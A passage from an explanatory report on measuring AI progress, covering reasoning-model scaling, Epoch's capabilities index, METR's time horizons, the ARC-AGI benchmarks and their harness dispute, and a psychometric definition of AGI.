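Researchers dispute whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that pretrained models given hundreds of attempts per problem solved at least as many problems as versions further trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests the training makes right answers more frequent but doesn't enable the model to solve new problems. Researchers at Nvidia replied that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never found. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning will eventually stop helping unless pretraining also improves.

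### More computation for each answer

*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, charted AIME accuracy against inference compute. The points lie close to a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated from the chart that a hundredfold increase raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. That is about 30 points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling.

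Developers can also have the model answer the same question many times. o1 solved 74% of AIME problems when it answered each one once, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's accuracy to 83%, so 64 times the computation added only nine points. Using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

The first few increases in computation per answer are small, because an ordinary answer uses so little. Later ones can be very large. On ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's o3 needed 172 times as much computation to score 87.5% as to score 75.7%.

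### Faster progress on Epoch's index

It is hard to measure progress over several years with a single test. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then fit this formula to all the known scores:

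expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from enough other models link their benchmarks.

Epoch set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a similar rate from Epoch of 14 points a year since late 2024, and a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

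Reasoning models may explain the acceleration, since they arrived at roughly the same time. Epoch's turning point comes five months before the o1 preview, but a fitted turning point could easily be off by several months, so the timing is at most weak evidence that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

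METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

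The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
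| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now lists Opus 4.5's time horizon as about 4.9 hours. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the January 2026 data, they doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward.

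METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). These last figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

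The index gives a similar result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year, compared with every seven to eight months at the earlier rate of 8 points a year. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

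### Why reliability matters and the longest values are doubtful

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

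METR has several reasons for distrusting its longest time horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. The other 26 times are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models had solved most of the tasks. When a model fails so few tasks, METR can't tell how much further it could go, which explains the enormous range for Opus 4.6. In Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

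The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which by itself made progress look faster. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it announced that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The November suite has longer tasks, but they are harder to time.

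In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR's tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and rarely involve mistakes with lasting consequences. METR rated its original tasks by how closely they resembled untidy real work, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since METR's 2025 paper found that models succeeded less often on the messier tasks but were improving. Still, his objection is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a 12-hour piece of someone's job. METR itself compares the people it times to new hires, who take longer than colleagues who know the project.

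### What caused the gains

The size of a training run is no longer a good guide to a model's ability. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch attributes to a shift toward training after pretraining. Before o1, developers used very little of their training compute at that stage. Reasoning methods then made extra compute there far more productive than a larger pretraining run. But reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI had limited time and hardware, so Epoch thinks it got a better result by training a smaller model this way than it would have with one the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more again.

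Algorithmic progress matters too, and Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI badly underestimated it. Genewein and colleagues report estimates ranging from about threefold a year to the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues found with their benchmark scale. Training computation grows fourfold a year, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute under the lower estimate and about 56% under the higher one.

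Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT showed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) that gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more computation. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers from an older type of network, the LSTM. Transformers' advantage grows with computation, so the switch helps very large models far more than small ones. Allowing for this, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain. Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress therefore appears only if developers also spend more on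 computation.

AI systems may now be contributing to their own improvement. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

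Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace.

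Even if METR is right, computation still matters because AI research assistants run on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices.

### Will the gains slow down?

Ord thinks they will. From the other half of OpenAI's o1 chart, he estimated that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. By that estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, whereas 100 times as much inference compute is enough. He argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient because it provides little information. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. During reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, a problem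 that gets worse as tasks get longer.

He also argues that developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning by a very large factor without adding much to the total only while it was a tiny fraction of the training budget. By late 2025, some developers were spending about as much on it as on pretraining, so another large increase would multiply the total cost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, makes the same argument and predicts that growth in METR's horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027. In a 2026 forum discussion, Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

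Ord's concern about inference is instead that if a model becomes more capable mainly by writing longer answers, its users have to pay for the longer answers every time. Epoch's researchers reply that this cost falls quickly, because later models reach the same score with fewer tokens and cheaper computation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or even thirteenfold. At tenfold a year, an answer that needs a hundred times the usual computation would cost as much in two years as a usual answer does now.

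Some evidence also suggests that models are improving without longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports that, with no written reasoning allowed, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached that level on 4.

Epoch's reply is convincing for abilities that already exist, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. Lower prices make last year's best performance cheap, but developers who want to go further still have to spend more. Epoch itself warned in 2025 that the rapid growth in reasoning training would have to slow once it used a large share of the available computation. The real test of Ord's prediction will come in 2027, but METR's November figures show no slowdown so far. METR also saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next twelve months, though it said it wasn't confident of this.

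### What this means for scaling

GPT-5 succeeded with less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that scaling in the narrow sense isn't the best way to improve AI. But pretraining may still help, because reinforcement learning works only when the pretrained model sometimes succeeds at a task.

The progress since 2024 is better evidence for scaling in the broad sense, at least after o1. Training LLMs to reason at length on checkable problems was a new method when OpenAI introduced it, so the initial jump came from an invention. Since then, developers have gained a great deal by spending more on the same general approach, but they have also kept adding new ideas. According to the Russian news report, OpenAI's researchers said in interviews that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders still can't separate the effect of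 those ideas from that of the spending.

### Work that a program can't check

Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards works best where answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks measure the same sort of work, so success on them could exaggerate progress elsewhere. METR found this in an earlier study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, in some cases because it lacked documentation or adequate tests.

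METR's November update reported continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, but it also found weaknesses on tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's data on its own research shows that agents perform much worse in everyday use than on METR's tasks. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at only 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an experienced employee is faster than METR's contractors and a vague request can make an agent fail. Naam adjusts for some of this, but OpenAI's staff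 may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

The lack of an automatic check can't be the whole explanation. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 43% on building research infrastructure, although code is usually easier to test than a message to colleagues. Agents did worst, at 25%, on code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Large existing systems have many parts that depend on each other, a difficulty that METR's self-contained tasks mostly leave out.

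The gains partly carry over to real research tasks. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two- to four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months, although Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability.

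## ARC-AGI: tests of learning something new

Reasoning models improved most at mathematics and code, for which developers have enormous amounts of practice material. ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) is a series of tests of how well a system solves problems unlike any it has practised on. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019. On each of the three versions, leading AI models scored close to zero at first and above 90% later. It is hard to tell how much of that rise comes from a general ability to learn and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

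### Intelligence as efficient learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence", the paper that introduced the test, Chollet argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than a collection of skills. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it enough practice or writing the right rules into it. A high score on that task then shows how well they prepared the system, and may show little about how it would handle a different task.

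A much simplified version of his measure is:

intelligence = difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has practised on. The difficulty of generalisation is how far the new task differs from both. The full measure also accounts for the level of skill reached and averages over many tasks. If a person and a program start a board game with comparable knowledge and become equally good at it, but the person needs 50 games and the program needs 5 million, the person is far more intelligent by this definition.

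Pretraining a model on more text adds to its experience, which is in the denominator. The model can therefore gain many skills without getting any better at acquiring them. To conclude that it will fail at new tasks, Chollet needs a further claim about how LLMs work. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, claims that an LLM that answers without reasoning at length can only retrieve patterns from its training data and interpolate between them. If so, scaling in the narrow sense should produce models that do well on a growing number of familiar tasks but still fail at simple unfamiliar ones.

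### The grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of rules, one of which is that objects move as if pulled by gravity. The first pair in a puzzle with this rule might show two red blocks floating in an otherwise empty grid, then the same blocks resting on the bottom row. The second pair might show a blue L-shape falling in the same way. Most people would conclude that colour and shape don't matter, so if the new grid contained three green blocks, they would draw all three at the bottom.

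An average puzzle takes people about 30 seconds. It requires no schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help. LLMs usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. The average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, ten times as long as before. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve all of them.

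### Scores on the first two versions

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's paper on the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, says that developers scaled up ordinary LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34%. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), puts the best score before 2024 at under 20%. Either way, the low scores despite so much scaling are good evidence for Chollet's prediction about scaling in the narrow sense. ARC Prize said in 2026 that the newest LLMs still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they didn't reason before answering.

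Progress resumed in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved the scores of 75.7% and 87.5% mentioned earlier. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts the cost at $200 a puzzle for the lower score and over $1,000 for the higher one. The true cost of the higher score may be far greater, given how much more computation that run used. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for about $0.49 a puzzle, roughly 1/400 of what o3 cost for its lower score.

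Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in the same way, but faster. eWeek reported launch scores of 0% for Claude 3.7, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 at $0.08 a puzzle, and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.004. The best score was still about 3% in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

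### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each level builds on what the previous ones taught. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. ARC Prize published 25 of them as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

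The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game, using as many actions as the human baseline on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. It scores 100%, 25% and about 6% on those levels and 0% on the other two. With weights from 1 to 5, its score for the game is about 11%.

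When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize removed the games that didn't meet this standard. The typical person doesn't complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. A score near 100% is therefore well above the human average.

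### How the earlier models failed

The best models scored 0.5% or less when ARC-AGI-3 came out. To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

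The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus discovered by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The models treated other games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and they wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. This looks like the retrieval of familiar patterns that Chollet had described.

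Sometimes a model won a level without working out why. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly interpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game of mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring and then wandered off into comparisons with Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so this analysis relies on a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.)

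### The dispute over the harness

Bigio and Sanders replied that much of the confusion came from the harness. After every move, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures would fit.

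OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer could use them and the developer hadn't created them for the test. He ruled out any harness built to solve ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that models tested with different settings might not be strictly comparable, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

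ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's memory features, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows how scores on the private games rose. The costs per game are ARC Prize's totals divided by 55, the number of private games.

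| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Standard | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | over $180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% | $475 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $342 |

The earliest scores aren't perfectly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize first used the second-best of ten players as its human baseline, then switched to a player nearer the middle, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Opus 4.6's score went from 0.25% to 0.5% between the two editions of the paper. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation also reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and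 didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the change can't explain much of the later rise in scores.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models or with its own predecessor. Many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, have instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those results come from two different tests. The Standard scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an eightfold improvement in one generation.

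The Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do in the form customers use. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. Playing under the Standard harness is a little like handing the game to a new player after every turn, along with a sheet of notes. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Since the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, Astra probably scored lower under the Standard harness more because of what it failed to write down than because it couldn't work out the rules.

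With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. But Astra cost roughly 19 times as much per game as a successful human tester, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 for attempting the game and another $5 for solving it.

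### General learning or practice for the test?

For the two grid versions, ARC Prize itself believes practice explains part of the rise in scores. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. After that, few private puzzles will be truly new to the model. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, though ARC Prize doesn't claim to know whether Google deliberately trained it for the test.

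Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, on nothing but ARC puzzles. After about four hours on a single graphics chip, it solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about the same percentage as o3 had solved on a different set. The model is not generally intelligent, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general learning unless we also know how the system was trained.

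The same worry applies less strongly to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and an early experiment suggests that narrow preparation doesn't transfer well between games. Researchers at Duke University used three of the public games to build a harness for Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game Opus scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that the models could read the grids well enough but lacked a strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*.

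Recent scores also show that ARC-AGI-3 requires something the grid puzzles don't. In ARC Prize's *Results* for October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.8% on the third. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6%. If these models had solved the grid puzzles through a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, they should have done better at the games.

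The leading models, by contrast, have now mastered all three. By 20 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. ARC Prize's table doesn't specify the harness for these results. The three companies reached these scores within about ten weeks of one another, which might mean that their models had become better learners in general, or that all three companies had trained on similar games. ARC Prize warned in its paper that a developer could generate large numbers of lookalike games for training. ARC Prize can keep its own games secret, but it can't inspect what the companies train on.

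There is some evidence of broader ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed by looking at the screen, and that it beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. These commercial games are unrelated to ARC-AGI's format, although Sol's training data could have included plenty about FireRed and the first Slay the Spire. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down each game's objects and rules in its own compact shorthand and used these notes to plan its moves. Opus 4.7 had missed this step with the paint bucket. The method would be useful in many unfamiliar situations, wherever Astra learned it.

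Both causes probably contributed. Targeted practice accounts for a good part of the rise on the grid puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 games are secret and varied, so practice alone is unlikely to have taken Astra to 99.9%, but outsiders can't measure how much it contributed.

Even if the improvement were entirely general, it wouldn't show that Astra is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's 2019 definition. Chollet's formula takes into account everything a player learned beforehand, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken inside the game. Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The test shows that, after all that training, Astra can learn a new game in fewer moves than most people.

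The results also don't support scaling in the narrow sense. Ten thousand times more pretraining barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, and the breakthrough came from models that developers had trained to reason. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but the model had still been trained with reinforcement learning. Scaling in the broad sense has a much better record, since models that reason at length came close to the maximum score on all three versions within two years of o3.

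### What ARC Prize says now

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, likewise calls the model a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

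ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and says it warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. That caution is reasonable, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and few possible moves, while real-world problems are often open-ended. But the foundation also says its tests measure the gap between AI and human intelligence, and it replaces each test when models master it. If every solved test turns out to have left out something important, it is hard to say what score would show that the gap had closed.

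The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. In April 2026 it was looking for an engineer to lead ARC-AGI-4 (onpagenews, *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark*, 2026). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be much harder to score than a game, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

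## Scoring AI on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure

ARC-AGI tests only the ability to work out unfamiliar rules. Intelligence tests for people cover many abilities, because someone who reasons well may still have a poor memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

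### The theory and the ten abilities

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The correlation is stronger between similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, than between a vocabulary test and a test of rotating shapes in the mind. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to sort tests into groups. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory draws on more than a century of studies of test correlations to arrange abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

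Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory's broad abilities and made each worth 10 points out of 100. The sample tasks below come from their paper.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
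| On-the-spot reasoning | work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
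| Auditory processing | say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Storage means learning something new and keeping it, while retrieval means recalling what is already stored. In retrieval, GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently but none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One question used to test for invented facts is about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought. In vision, GPT-5 earned points for recognising and generating images but none for spatial reasoning, such as mentally folding a flat shape into a cube.

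Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, which reasoning training should improve most. Storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores are some evidence that abilities don't all rise together as developers spend more.

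Hendrycks and colleagues describe the test's tasks but set no fixed questions. Graders decide for themselves whether a system can do the tasks, so two graders may give different scores. Full marks require mastery of all ten abilities, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. Some of those models would probably score higher. For example, all three reasoning points that GPT-5 missed were on tasks that require finding hidden rules, which the best models now do very well in the ARC-AGI games.

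### What an average hides

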